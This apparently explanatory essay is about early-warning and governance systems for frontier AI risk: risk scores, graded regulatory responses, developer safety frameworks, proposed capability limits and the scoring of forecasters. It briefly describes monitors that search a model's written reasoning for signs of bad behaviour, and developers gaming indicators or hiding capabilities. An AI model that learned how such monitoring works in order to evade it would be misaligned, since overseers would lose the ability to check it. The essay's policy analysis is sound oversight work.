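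Any indicator that triggers regulation gives developers a reason to improve the number without improving safety. Mehta proposes a risk score that multiplies a model's effective training compute by ratings, from 0 to 1, for how autonomously it acts and how many systems it can affect. A developer that rated its model's autonomy at 0.4 instead of 0.8 would halve the score. Banks similarly chose favourable assumptions in their own risk models. International banking rules now limit the benefit by requiring that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets count as no less than 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Mehta wants AI developers to publish both their own score and a standard one, so that outsiders can see the difference.

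### Agreeing on responses in advance

To set a threshold for each response in advance, officials can compare its cost with its benefit. In the simplest rule, a response is worthwhile if the probability of the event, multiplied by the harm the response would prevent, exceeds its cost. The units below are arbitrary, and each row counts only the cost and benefit added to the row above:

| Response | Extra cost | Extra harm prevented if the event is coming | Worthwhile above |
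|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for documents | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Require tests by outside evaluators | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Restrict training or use | 100 | 200 | 50% |

With these figures, the 10% starting probability justifies a request for documents, one signal justifies tests, and two independent signals justify restrictions. An analyst who mistook a copied press report for an independent signal would restrict a company when the evidence supported only tests.

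Developers' safety frameworks contain similar steps. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds slightly below the capability levels it considers critical. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which will usually mean more safeguards. If the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. Changing it is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company did so for that reason or because the threshold was inconvenient.

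METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, is more explicit about what happens next. A developer starts with cheap benchmarks and sets its own thresholds for them, which METR leaves blank. If a model reaches any threshold, the responsible staff tell the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company, and full testing for dangerous capabilities begins. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate for the model, it must halt frontier development until it can.

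The documents also differ on who decides. Under METR's template, a committee and an outside organisation make the final decision on which capabilities a model lacks, and a named person is responsible for ensuring that the tests take place. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to deploy a risky model to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new lower tier of risk levels but criticises the governance section as thin, with little outside accountability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

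Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising its framework in August, just after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. The breach was a good reason to revise it, but safety rules are a weak commitment if the company bound by them can change them when they start to matter.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits under which all developers would agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring their models. One such milestone, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), is an alternative to systems that search a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece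 of text. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would apply.

Perplexity would be a weak trigger by itself. Exame notes that developers use different data and that gains after pre-training may not show up in perplexity, so a model could become much more capable through reinforcement learning without approaching the limit. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published its own models' results, but that outsiders can't verify them because they come from tests on its internal code. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's later statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

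Mehta would have a government body coordinate the response. In his American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive reports and the government's AI testing centre would assess them, although neither had the power to demand reports when he wrote in July. He warns that a government could misuse such a system to spy on developers or punish those out of political favour. He would therefore limit by law how officials may use the data and make the system expire unless legislators renew it.

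### Do false alarms waste credibility?

Officials who respond to several warnings of events that never happen may ignore the next one. This is a serious objection, because even when a warning correctly puts the probability of an event at 28%, the event will fail to occur 72 times out of 100. If every such warning led to restrictions, companies would soon have good grounds to complain, and governments would probably abandon the system.

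Graded responses reduce the harm from these errors. In the example above, a warning at 28% leads to outside tests, which add a tenth of the cost that restrictions would. The tests also provide new evidence, so a false alarm may end with a lower probability and no further action. Stating the probability also helps, because an official who heard "28%" has less reason to feel misled by a false alarm than one who heard "soon".

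Graded responses also give developers less reason to hide their capabilities. Mehta worries that if strict rules apply suddenly at a fixed milestone, companies may race to pass it first or conceal their progress. He therefore prefers requirements that rise gradually, based on measurements from the previous weeks or quarters.

Gradual steps can be too slow if capabilities jump, so Mehta adds a second kind of trigger, which tightens controls immediately if a model crosses a threshold on a test for dangerous capabilities. Even low-effort responses can lose their effect if officials use them too often, because a company that receives the same request for documents every month will eventually assign it to a junior employee.

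### Scoring the monitoring system

Analysts should be scored like any other forecaster. They need to keep dated snapshots that cover misses and quiet periods, and to give each forecast a precise question, a deadline, a probability and the evidence behind it. SynMax's check of its own construction forecasts would have been more convincing if an outsider had held the forecasts and chosen which ones to test.

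The Brier score also works for forecasters. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the running example, where the event happens 10% of the time, forecasters would have these average scores in the long run:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Uses two independent signals correctly | 0.066 |
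| Uses one signal correctly | 0.079 |
| Always says 10% | 0.090 |
| Always says 0% | 0.100 |
| Uses one signal but counts it twice | 0.102 |

The forecaster who counts one signal twice does worse than someone who always says that nothing will happen.

The table also shows why a short record can make a bad system look good. Until an event occurs, a forecaster who always says 0% has a perfect score. The CIA's tests had this weakness. For five of the six analysts in 1969, Bayes' rule gave lower probabilities of war than their intuition did, and the rule looked better because no war came. Fisk valued the method more as a way to track analysts' reasoning than as a proven forecasting tool. Schweitzer conceded that his team had correctly predicted only non-events.

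Collecting enough real cases takes a long time. If a system follows five developers and makes one forecast for each every six months, the signal in the example will appear about 2.5 times a year. Collecting 25 warnings, each with a 28% probability, would therefore take ten years. About 7 should come true, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 3 to 11, and the industry would have changed greatly by then.

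Analysts can learn faster by replaying past cases using only the evidence available at the time. This takes discipline, because it is hard to ignore what happened next. Mehta also suggests exercises in which officials face an invented emergency, such as a simultaneous gain in capability at several developers, while observers time their response. An exercise can test whether a warning reaches the right people, but not whether the probabilities are accurate.

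If a government restricts a model after a warning and no harm follows, the warning will look like a false alarm, even if the restriction prevented the harm. Analysts can reduce this problem by forecasting the capability as well as the harm, and by recording what officials did in response. A test might then confirm that the model had the dangerous capability, even though nobody had the chance to use it.
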